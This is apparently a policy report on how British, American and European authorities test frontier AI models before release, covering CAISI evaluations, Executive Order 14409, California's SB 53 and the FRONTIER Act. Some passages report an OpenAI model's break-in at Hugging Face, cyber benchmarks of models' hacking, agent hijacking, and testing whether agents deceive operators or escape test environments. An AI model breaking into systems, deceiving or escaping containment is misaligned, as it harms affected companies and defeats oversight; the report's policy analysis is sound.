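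The official told Politico that the United States wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI, and AISI reportedly wouldn't get to test the company's new Claude Opus 5.5 either. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

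The American reasoning makes some sense. If a model can find unknown flaws in government computers, each extra group with early access adds some risk, and a government would want to fix its own systems first. But AISI's job includes helping Britain prepare for the same attacks, and it needs access to the model to do that.

Going first also means running two tests one after the other when they could run at the same time. If each government needed two weeks, a developer that waited for both would wait four weeks instead of two, which would cost another $7m at the invented rate. A developer in a hurry would more likely release the model without the British test. That would mainly hurt Britain, which would lose its chance to examine the model before release.

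On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the administration had already reversed its decision and that American companies could again give AISI early access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) carried the report but had no confirmation from President Trump's representatives or from either company.

The episode showed that AISI's access to models isn't secure, even though public funding means it doesn't need developers' money. Most of the models it wants to test come from companies in another country, whose government can interfere with that access. Earlier in 2026, according to Bloomberg, the US government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. A British law could keep such a model off the British market until AISI had tested it, but it couldn't make the US government lift the block.

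## The United States: voluntary federal testing before release

The American testing centre that ran joint tests with AISI also tests frontier models at public expense and by agreement with the companies, on about an eighth of AISI's budget. Since June 2026 it has shared this work with the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic spy agency, under a framework that the White House chose not to publish.

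### From two agreements to five

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic became the first companies to sign testing agreements with the centre, then called the US AI Safety Institute. They agreed to give NIST, the centre's parent body, access to their major new models before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the agreements did not cover some frontier developers or provide for telling the public about the tests.

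Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that CAISI then renegotiated the first two agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, which AISI also requests. Specialists from other agencies can join the tests, some of which may take place in classified facilities.

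Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) describes an order for the executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The centre's current name, CAISSI, presumably comes from that order.

### What the published tests measured

CAISI has published only a few of its evaluations. The first two, done with AISI in late 2024, covered Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The main ones since have covered Chinese models. In September 2025 CAISI reported security weaknesses in several DeepSeek models. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it the most capable Chinese model so far, but about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

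To make such comparisons, CAISI puts models on a common scale, even if they have taken partly different tests. In the simplest version of this method, each model has an ability, a, and each task has a difficulty, d. The odds that the model solves the task, meaning its successes divided by its failures, are

odds = 10^((a − d)/400).

A model that solves a task half the time has 1-to-1 odds of success. A model rated 400 points higher has 10-to-1 odds on the same task, so it succeeds in 10 of every 11 attempts, or 91%. Such a scale lets an authority compare a new model with older ones without rerunning every test, but the estimate is unreliable if the new model has taken only a few tests.

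NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers the general ability, hacking and safeguards of an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It found that the model's general ability matched that of an OpenAI model released six months earlier. GLM-5.2 refused fewer sensitive biology questions than American models and would help develop cyberattacks. It seemed harder to hijack or jailbreak than other open Chinese models, although anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can bypass its safeguards.

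The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, covered only hacking. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests. One, ExploitBench, is a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University that uses 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model tries to progress from crashing the program to running code of its choice on the target. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. It never managed to run its own code, while the leading models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

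The second test, The Last Ones, is a practice company network that a human expert would need about 20 hours to break into. The attack has 32 steps. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models finished it six and seven times. With only ten attempts, Kimi K3's true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The practice network also has no defenders, so the test may overstate what a model could do to a real company.

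NIST published these results a week after Kimi K3's release but called them preliminary, partly because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests the institutes could run. The broader assessment of GLM-5.2 took longer. It was finished 22 days after that model's release, and NIST published it nine days later.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, changing the arrangements for American models. An earlier draft proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*. The final text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is much less demanding for developers.

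The order gave officials 60 days to create a classified benchmark of how well AI models can hack, and to choose a threshold on it. The director of the NSA decides whether a model reaches the threshold and becomes a "covered frontier model", after consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials. Developers don't automatically learn where the threshold is, because officials share the assessments only "as appropriate".

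A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is likely to qualify. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days. The developer and the government then choose "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, to use the model before everyone else.

Anthropic had already tried something similar with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build complete cyberattacks on its own. The company first gave the model to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Such early access gives defenders time to fix their systems before attackers can use an equally capable model.

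The 30 days come before release to trusted partners. Some news reports incorrectly said they come before release to the public. If the government used all 30 days and the partners then had the model for two weeks (a hypothetical figure), the public would wait 44 days.

The order explicitly rules out using this section to create a mandatory licence or permit for new models, so under this order a developer can refuse the review and still release its model. The order also provides no new money. Its benchmark measures only hacking, so a model could score well below the threshold and still give dangerous help to somebody making a biological weapon.

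### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the detailed framework by its 1 August deadline, according to a White House official cited in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). Three days later, they showed it to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) notes that the order classifies the benchmark and threshold but not the framework. An official told Axios that the White House didn't have to share the framework with everyone just because it was unclassified. CBS News (2026) reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished.

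Most of what outsiders know comes from Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which relied on people briefed at the August meeting. The framework covers only closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. During the review, the developer keeps the model in a high-security environment, limits its employees' access and logs who uses it. Officials from several agencies take part, and they want versions as close as possible to the ones the public will get.

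It is unclear which companies have joined. Nolan (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement (*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*), but the White House announced no agreements afterwards, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). DiMolfetta (2026) reported that in late August the NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part (*NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The five companies with CAISI agreements have at least agreed to federal testing in general, and Semafor expected the framework to resemble the tests already under way (*White House silent on public release of its AI framework*).

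The secrecy drew criticism from people who disagree about regulation. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter federal rules, said a rulebook that only technology companies had seen could not protect the public. Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank that generally opposes regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

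There are good reasons to keep the benchmark secret, since developers could train on it and attackers could learn from it, but these reasons apply much less to the testing procedure. NIST keeps its face photographs secret but publishes the rules for entering, the order of the checks and the form of the results. A small developer can work out from those rules what taking part would cost, which it can't do with the White House framework.

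### What a developer gives up and what it gets

Delay is probably the largest cost. At the invented rate of $0.5m for each day that a finished model waits, a 30-day review would cost $15m. That is more than four times the $3.3m each developer saved in the invented example when all three authorities accepted the central test. Because officials want near-final versions, the developer has little work left on the model while it waits. The cost would be much lower if the review took a week or if the company was planning a slow release anyway.

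Limits on employees' access could also be expensive. Nolan thinks they might restrict a company's use of its own model during the review. AI companies rely on their newest models for programming and research, so a strict limit would slow other projects too. It might also prevent accidents, since an unreleased OpenAI model was partly responsible for the company's recent break-ins. Developers couldn't estimate the cost without knowing how strict the limit is.

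The Congressional Research Service expects that companies may face more probing questions about how they designed and trained a model and about the results of their own attack tests. It also warns that federal systems holding such details would attract hackers. Developers can fix flaws in their own security but have little control over the security of government computers.

The order doesn't excuse developers who take part from any other duty. No other authority has to accept the result, so this again matches the case in the invented example where developers pay for an extra round of access and save nothing. Bills in Congress would tie federal testing to relief from state law. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six AI companies also signed a voluntary accord with Trump in late September on internal controls, audits and board oversight.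 A company that joined both programmes would have more to do than before.

Government purchasing is a more promising source of savings. NIST lists an agreement for the centre to help the General Services Administration evaluate AI that the government buys for its USAi platform. If purchasing officials relied on tests the centre had already run, vendors wouldn't have to repeat them.

Developers get useful information from the tests. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI announced that its work with NIST had uncovered two new vulnerabilities in its systems. OpenAI's engineers first thought the flaws were harmless, but researchers combined them with a known way of hijacking an AI agent. The combination could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites.

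Developers may also hope to avoid trouble with the government. Forlini reports that in June the government used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market, then let them back after working with the company on security. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July after working closely with officials, and Google gave the government early access to a cybersecurity model that same month. The companies might have cooperated anyway, but after the action against Anthropic's models, a large developer could reasonably think that refusing the review was risky, even though it is legally voluntary.

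Companies outside the framework avoid these costs, and Nolan reports that this could help some of them catch up with the leaders. However, open-model developers worry that customers will prefer closed products that look "government-approved". If they are right, customers could treat the test as a certificate even though it has no legal force, and developers without access to it could not overcome that disadvantage by spending more on compliance.

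### A small budget and a halt to public reports

CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. The think tank IFP puts the center's operating budget at $15 million and estimates that the center needs at least $84 million a year for the AI readiness work in Trump's AI Action Plan. Even the higher budget is small for this kind of work. At the prices EquiStamp's chief executive gave, buying information about twenty unpublished software flaws for one hacking test would take a tenth to a fifth of a $10 million budget.

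If CAISI had spent $10 million a year on testing from the first agreements until May 2026, its 40 evaluations would have cost less than $500,000 each. The same kind of calculation for AISI gave at most £4.4 million per model. CAISI can't have built many expensive new tests of its own, but some of its tests may have been very good, since its staff could borrow experts from other agencies and reuse public benchmarks.

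The centre has also struggled to keep a director. In April 2026 the government hired one and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and since then the head of NIST has also run the centre.

CAISI's public reports have become a political problem. In June the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models (DIGITIMES Asia, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). Senator Ted Budd objected that month in a letter praising the centre's public work on Chinese models and asking the White House to let it publish where possible (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026).

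The centre has kept publishing some work since the reported halt. NIST lists three model assessments from that period, of GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, as well as guidance on preparing for incidents and a draft on measuring how much AI helps people do dangerous things. All three assessments are of Chinese models, so an American company choosing an AI system can read a recent government report on a Chinese system, but not an equally detailed one on the American system it is more likely to buy.

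This selective publication also makes it harder to judge CAISI's independence. When NIST tests face recognition, it publishes every vendor's result by name, so outsiders would notice if one were left out. If CAISI withheld an embarrassing result about an American model, nobody outside the government and the company would know. Secrecy may be justified for some hacking results, but the government could publish a summary or a list of the models it had tested without helping an attacker.

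### Closer to the White House

In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that people at CAISSI had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

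Critics worry that politicians could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Political pressure could also hurt a company that had fallen out with the president. Neither news agency reported that anyone had changed a result, but an agency with little money, no permanent director and no regular publication of its results is poorly placed to resist such pressure.

Others think the centre might gain influence and perhaps money by moving closer to the president. A White House official told The Information that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department prompted the move. The argument is serious, because even a perfect test is useless if decision-makers don't read the result, and AISI, which has far more money, also sits inside a government department. But CAISSI could brief the White House without taking instructions from it, and its budget was still $10 million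 in November. If the move does bring more money, CAISSI's staff will also depend more on the officials who secured it.

### The NSA as judge of its own test

The NSA brings skills and secret knowledge about hacking that a small civilian centre can't match. The arrangement's weakness, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), is that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it. No qualified outsider can catch a mistake. If the benchmark overstated a model's ability to hack, the model's developer could face an unnecessary review and struggle to show why the NSA was wrong.

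The Federation proposes using federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These are non-profit or university organisations that work for the government under long-term contracts. Candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. They already have secure buildings and staff who work on AI and cybersecurity. Government agencies would still make the final decision, as they do under FedRAMP.

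These centres would be more independent of AI companies than FedRAMP's assessors, because the companies wouldn't choose or pay them. They would be less independent of the government, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, already funds them. They are therefore better suited to finding technical mistakes than to resisting political pressure. The Federation admits that an extra assessor would take time and money, but thinks this is manageable because the contracts and facilities already exist. If the assessor started only after the NSA had finished, a developer could easily wait another week or two. Having the assessor check the benchmark once, before anyone used it on a model, would avoid most of that delay.

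### Anthropic, OpenAI and trust in the government

Anthropic has had two serious disputes with the government that tests its models. The first is with the Pentagon, which designated the company a supply-chain risk. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), the dispute began when Anthropic wanted assurances that the government wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. A federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one in September 2026. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A California court had ruled in August that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation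 for the company's speech.

The second dispute is over the suspension in June, when, according to the Congressional Research Service, the government required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. The Service suggests that Congress consider how such action affects companies' willingness to comply. A government that has good evidence that a model is dangerous should be able to act on it. But if that evidence might come from a voluntary test, a developer has a reason to show the tester as little as possible. Specialists from across the government can take part in CAISI's evaluations, so a developer also has to assume that what it shows the centre may reach agencies with other aims.

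OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, according to the Associated Press. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes the company's work with CAISI and AISI as a way to strengthen safeguards and make tests more reliable. Companies have reasons to be polite about a government partner, so Microsoft's praise is weak evidence. OpenAI's request is slightly stronger evidence, because better tests could also produce worse results for OpenAI.

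OpenAI may simply want a competent, predictable tester. If the government is going to intervene in releases anyway, a developer would probably rather deal with a well-funded technical centre than with a changing group of officials. OpenAI would also gain if only large companies could easily manage federal testing, although there is no evidence that this was its motive.

Anthropic still seems to trust the centre's technical work. It attended the August meeting, and in Anthropic's own study of GLM-5.3, Fasano and colleagues cited CAISI's finding that it was the most capable open-weight model at hacking. That finding supported Anthropic's argument about a rival, so the company lost nothing by citing it. But a developer can trust a tester's measurements and still worry about what the rest of the government will do with them.

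More money for CAISSI would improve the measurements but wouldn't remove that worry. Clear limits on how other agencies may use the results would do more to ease it. The order calls for rules on confidentiality, intellectual property and the use of what developers hand over, but it leaves the details to the unpublished framework. A developer that wasn't at the August meeting would have to decide whether to trust those protections without having read them.

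## A federal testing agreement in place of state requirements

OpenAI argued in 2025 that a developer with a federal testing agreement should not also have to meet California's AI safety requirements. This is the most direct claim from industry that central testing should cut compliance costs. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (2025), a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom dated 11 August, OpenAI's chief of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked California to treat frontier developers as compliant if they had a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI or had signed the EU's Code of Practice. The code is voluntary and helps companies show they are following the EU's AI Act.

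Such a rule is a form of deemed compliance, in which passing one authority's test or joining its scheme counts as meeting another authority's requirement. It lets an authority promise in advance to accept another's result. In the invented example of six developers and three authorities, nearly all the savings depended on that acceptance.

OpenAI's version required very little of developers. A company could have counted as compliant before federal testers had seen its model, and even if the model later did badly. OpenAI already had a federal testing agreement, but Google, Microsoft and xAI would have had to rely on the European code until May 2026.

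### The case for the request

Lehane argued mainly that state rules would duplicate existing ones, because the European code already required much of what California was considering. He added that federal testers could do reviews "that a state simply cannot do", since some tests need sensitive information and national security expertise. Even nomadsvagabonds (2025), who attacks the letter at length in *The Safe Harbor Trap*, agrees that California shouldn't run its own tests on classified biological threats.

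The worry about duplicate testing was reasonable at the time. In 2024 Newsom had vetoed a bill that would have required safety testing of some models before release, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. When Lehane wrote his letter, the bill's successor, SB 53, still required outside audits starting in 2030. A legislative committee removed that requirement later that month.

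The arguments about small companies and China are weaker. Lehane asked California to spare startups, but the state could simply exempt them, and few startups make the kind of model that CAISI tests. He also wrote that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey state laws and would benefit if those laws burdened their American rivals. But Chinese companies are no more likely to sign a voluntary agreement with the US government.

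### What a developer would save

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, does not provide for testing by the state, so a federal test has no state test to replace. California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) covers developers that use more than 10^26 calculations to train a model, and its heaviest duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. It deals with catastrophic risks, such as a model helping to cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident.

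| What SB 53 requires of a large developer | How much a federal testing agreement would contribute |
|---|---|
| Publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and follow it | Little, because the tests measure the model and not the company's decisions |
| Publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model | Some evidence, if the government lets the company publish it |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days | Little, because a test can find a danger but can't report an accident |
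| Send the state regular summaries of the risks from its own use of its models | Perhaps some evidence about unreleased models |
| Protect employees who report dangers | Nothing |

Deemed compliance would therefore have saved developers paperwork, much of which already existed. The legislature noted that the major developers were publishing safety plans voluntarily, and SB 53 lets a company put the required information in the report it would normally write about a new model. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) similarly found that across the states, the strictest bills failed, while modest ones that matched industry practice became law.

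Suppose, with invented numbers, that a large developer needs three full-time employees, at $400,000 a year each, to meet California's rules. Deemed compliance would save it $1.2m a year, or 0.24% of $500m in revenue. If the company joined federal testing only to get this exemption and submitted four models a year, secure access at $0.2m per model would use up $0.8m of the saving. If each day of delay cost $0.5m, delaying one model by a day would then leave the company worse off. A company that was taking the federal tests anyway would keep the whole $1.2m. OpenAI (2025) said in its summary of the letter that large firms could absorb such costs but early-stage teams often could not.

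The saving would be larger if many states passed conflicting rules. OpenAI warned of about 1,000 AI bills in state legislatures that year, but New York and Illinois have since passed laws that largely follow California's. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) lists some differences from California's law, including a 72-hour deadline for incident reports in both states and required outside audits in Illinois. A developer can meet all three states' deadlines by always using the shortest one, so of these differences, only the audits are likely to cost much.

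### If the federal test is weak, secret or withdrawn

nomadsvagabonds draws a useful distinction between harmonisation and substitution. Under harmonisation, governments align their definitions and cut repeated paperwork, but each can still enforce its own law. Under substitution, which is what OpenAI requested, the state gives up that power. The essay also objects that CAISI concentrates on national security, that its results may be classified, and that California can't enforce a federal agreement. (Several passages that the essay presents as quotations don't match the letter, but these objections don't depend on them.)

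The centre reportedly stopped publishing reports in June 2026, which strengthened the objections. Under OpenAI's proposal, California might have had to treat a developer as compliant based on tests whose results its own officials couldn't read. If the tests were weak, the state would have inherited their errors, as federal agencies did when they relied on FedRAMP's approval of a Microsoft product.

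A federal agency could also end an agreement for reasons unrelated to safety. After a dispute like Anthropic's with the Pentagon, a company might lose its exemption in California even though it was as careful as before. Federal officials would then have one more way to pressure it.

Supporters of OpenAI's proposal could reply that the state law is weak too. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, points out that xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a "barebones" plan, and that California has no realistic way to require more detail. A competent secret test could reveal more about a model than such a plan. This is a good reason to want federal testing, but it doesn't show that testing can replace the published plan.

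Developers may also be able to save money without deemed compliance. Under SB 53, they must describe how they use third parties to assess risks and how involved outside evaluators were with each new model. If federal testers count as third parties, which the wording seems to allow, a developer could cite their work instead of hiring a private tester to repeat it. This would reduce the cost of testing, which is higher than the cost of paperwork, and California would keep all its powers.

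### How far California lets federal rules stand in

SB 53 allows federal rules to replace state ones only for incident reporting. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document for this purpose. Its reporting standards must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and it must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. It doesn't have to require reports to California, so a developer could send one report to the federal government instead of reporting to both.

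A developer that wants to use this option must tell the Office. California then treats the developer as compliant to the extent that it follows the federal rule. If it breaks the federal rule, it also breaks state law, and a large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If the federal rule no longer meets the conditions, the Office must revoke the designation, and the state duty applies again.

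A testing agreement with CAISI couldn't qualify as a federal substitute, because it isn't a law, a regulation or a guidance document. The safety plan, the reports on new models and the summaries of internal risks have no federal substitute. SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it or where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. A company might argue that its testing agreement is such a contract, but it would presumably escape only the duties it couldn't perform without breaking the agreement.

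California therefore gave OpenAI only a small part of what it had asked for. The saving is tiny because critical incidents should be rare, but the state doesn't have to rely on a federal rule that has been weakened or no longer exists.

### OpenAI asks for a stronger state law

SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report its models' break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. Under the law, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI itself disclosed the break-in.

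On 21 August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. According to The Next Web, OpenAI wanted developers to monitor them for conduct that could get past another company's security and expose that company's confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity protections throughout development. The legislative session was in its final days, and it was unclear whether the change could pass in time.

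OpenAI had a federal testing agreement when the break-in happened. If California had granted the company's 2025 request, OpenAI would have counted as compliant throughout, although SB 53 as enacted didn't catch the problem either. OpenAI has since asked for a duty that a testing agreement can't replace, because the danger arose inside the company during its own tests. Nathan Calvin, who has followed OpenAI's dealings with the bill, welcomed the new request but found the company's statement that it had supported SB 53 "a little funny".

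Lehane now wants a national law with mandatory safety standards. OpenAI calls its strategy "reverse federalism", in which states pass compatible laws that eventually become a national standard. This would still reduce duplication, but developers would have to follow binding rules to benefit.

### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a national standard on 4 June 2026. Their draft, the Great American AI Act, would have blocked, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. This approach, called preemption, goes further than deemed compliance, which leaves the state rule in place for developers that don't use the alternative.

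The draft would have put CAISI in charge of the new system and authorised $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029. The centre's appropriation was then $15 million, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act (discussion draft)* (2026). The new amount would have exceeded IFP's estimate of the centre's needs, but the centre would also have had to license and supervise private auditors.

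CAISI would have kept its role in testing. The Future of Privacy Forum describes a voluntary federal programme to test foundation models, AI agents and robots that contain such models. However, every developer with revenue above $500 million would have had to hire a licensed private auditor, called an independent verification organisation, to check every six months whether the developer was following its safety plan and whether the plan was good enough. CAISI could have ordered extra audits, for example after a serious incident.

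The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office shows how the draft would have divided most of the costs.

| Cost | Who would have paid |
|---|---|
| CAISI's budget | Taxpayers, with additional fees from auditors and large developers |
| Voluntary federal tests | Presumably taxpayers, while developers paid to provide access |
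| Use of national laboratories for testing | Presumably the users, unless the Commerce Secretary waived the charge |
| Compulsory audits | Large developers |
| Safety plans and incident reports | Developers |
| Losses caused by a model that an auditor had checked | Not the auditor, which would have been immune from such claims |

Large developers would probably have paid more overall. They would have filed reports under one federal standard instead of three state laws, but the federal plans and reports would have been much the same as California's. If each audit cost $1m (an invented figure), two a year would cost more than the $1.2m of California paperwork in the earlier example. The sponsors' summary included no option for a developer to use a voluntary federal test in place of an audit, so the draft didn't give developers the exchange that OpenAI had proposed.

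Smaller developers had more to gain from the draft. It would have overridden a California law that makes developers of any size publish summaries of their training data, and the draft's audits wouldn't have applied to smaller developers.

Trahan's office argued that private auditors would be more agile than a federal regulator. Bullock worried more about their incentives, warning that auditors paid by AI companies may compete to cause their customers the least trouble. He thought federal licensing could prevent this better than Illinois's law, which relies on general auditing standards. He also noted that a developer could hire an auditor, give it full access and then possibly ignore its advice without penalty.

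Bullock considered the federal rules the best yet proposed but opposed the draft because it would preempt state laws. He expected courts to look at what a state law does in practice, whatever its wording. The Supreme Court once found that federal law overrode a California ban on selling certain meat, because the ban worked as a command to slaughterhouses. By the same reasoning, the draft could have blocked some state laws on children's chatbots if companies could comply only by changing how they trained their models. It would also have stopped states, for three years, from responding to new risks. On the right, the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that Representative Chip Roy called preemption a "non-starter".

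### A narrower bill with more private auditing

The sponsors introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no federal testing programme, so the bill relies on private auditors for outside checks. The bill would preempt only state rules on safety disclosures, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks from frontier models.

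The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would place heavier requirements on larger developers. Those that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and earned more than $50 million would need an annual audit of whether they follow their safety plans. Those that have spent at least $10 billion and earned more than $5 billion would also need a licensed auditor to continuously assess whether their safety measures are adequate. Developers could pay for their own annual audits, but the payment could not depend on the result. Large developers would also pay fees to fund a federal register.

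The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, initially for up to 45 days. If a suspension cost the developer $0.5m a day, an invented figure, 45 days would cost $22.5m. But the developer could demand a hearing, and no other federal official could restrict a model on the same grounds. This arrangement might suit companies better than the sudden export controls the government imposed on Anthropic in June.

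The changes won over some critics. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, endorsed the new bill, according to Capitol Releases. Bullock called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", though he still saw flaws. Daniel King, of the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, liked that the bill licenses auditors instead of writing detailed technical standards into law.

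In August, Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that one of the bill's sponsors wanted to add rules on containing models after the Hugging Face break-in. The House had sent the bill to two committees the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that senators had also worked on a separate draft that would let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws.

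### Cantwell's framework and the bills planned for 2027

In October 2026, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed a larger role for government testing. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes six principles but no bill text. NIST would set standards for frontier models, the government and outside groups would test the models continuously, and independent auditors would confirm that developers met the standards.

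Under this plan, developers would have to undergo testing to meet federal standards. The June draft made federal testing voluntary and required only the audits. A committee aide suggested that government experts might test whether a model can help design biological or nuclear weapons, while private testers might check whether agents deceive their operators or escape from test environments. This would use the government's classified knowledge where it matters most and leave other tests to private laboratories, which can expand more easily.

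Unless the testers accepted one another's results, though, developers could face repeated requests for access to the same model, as well as an audit. The aide said enforcement still had to be negotiated, and Roll Call's account does not specify who would pay for the tests.

Cantwell could lead the committee from January, because Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) relays a Reuters report that the party is preparing bills to require independent testing of advanced AI systems, strengthen consumer protection and possibly clarify when AI companies are liable for harm. The report named no specific bill, and any that passed would need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. For now, a developer with a federal testing agreement must still comply with SB 53.

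## The European Union: sandboxes, test facilities and the AI Office

The European Union (EU) requires by law much of what British and American testers can only request. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts the heaviest duties on two groups. Companies that sell "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or forms part of a medical device, will have to show that each system meets requirements on accuracy, data, documentation and human oversight. Companies that make general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, must document them and test the most powerful ones for serious risks.

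Public bodies can help with testing, or carry it out, in three ways. A regulatory sandbox lets a company develop and test a system under a regulator's supervision. Testing and experimentation facilities offer realistic places to try out AI products. The AI Office, part of the European Commission (the EU's executive), can evaluate general-purpose models itself.

| | Regulatory sandbox | Test facility | AI Office evaluation |
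|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Articles 57 and 58 of the AI Act | An EU funding programme | Article 92 of the AI Act |
| Who can use it | Companies that meet the selection criteria | Companies in four sectors | Nobody applies, because the AI Office chooses the models |
| Who pays | Mostly national taxpayers | The EU, member states and users | The EU, while developers pay to provide access |
| Legal value of the result | Evidence that assessors must view favourably | Ordinary evidence | Evidence for enforcement, not a certificate |

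### From application to exit report

A company applies to the national authority that runs the sandbox. *Article 58*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the authority to reply within three months. The company and the authority then agree on a plan for what to test, how and for how long. The tests may include real users. The authority advises the company on what the law requires. Afterwards, it writes an exit report on the activities and results. If the company asks, the authority also provides written proof of what the company completed successfully.

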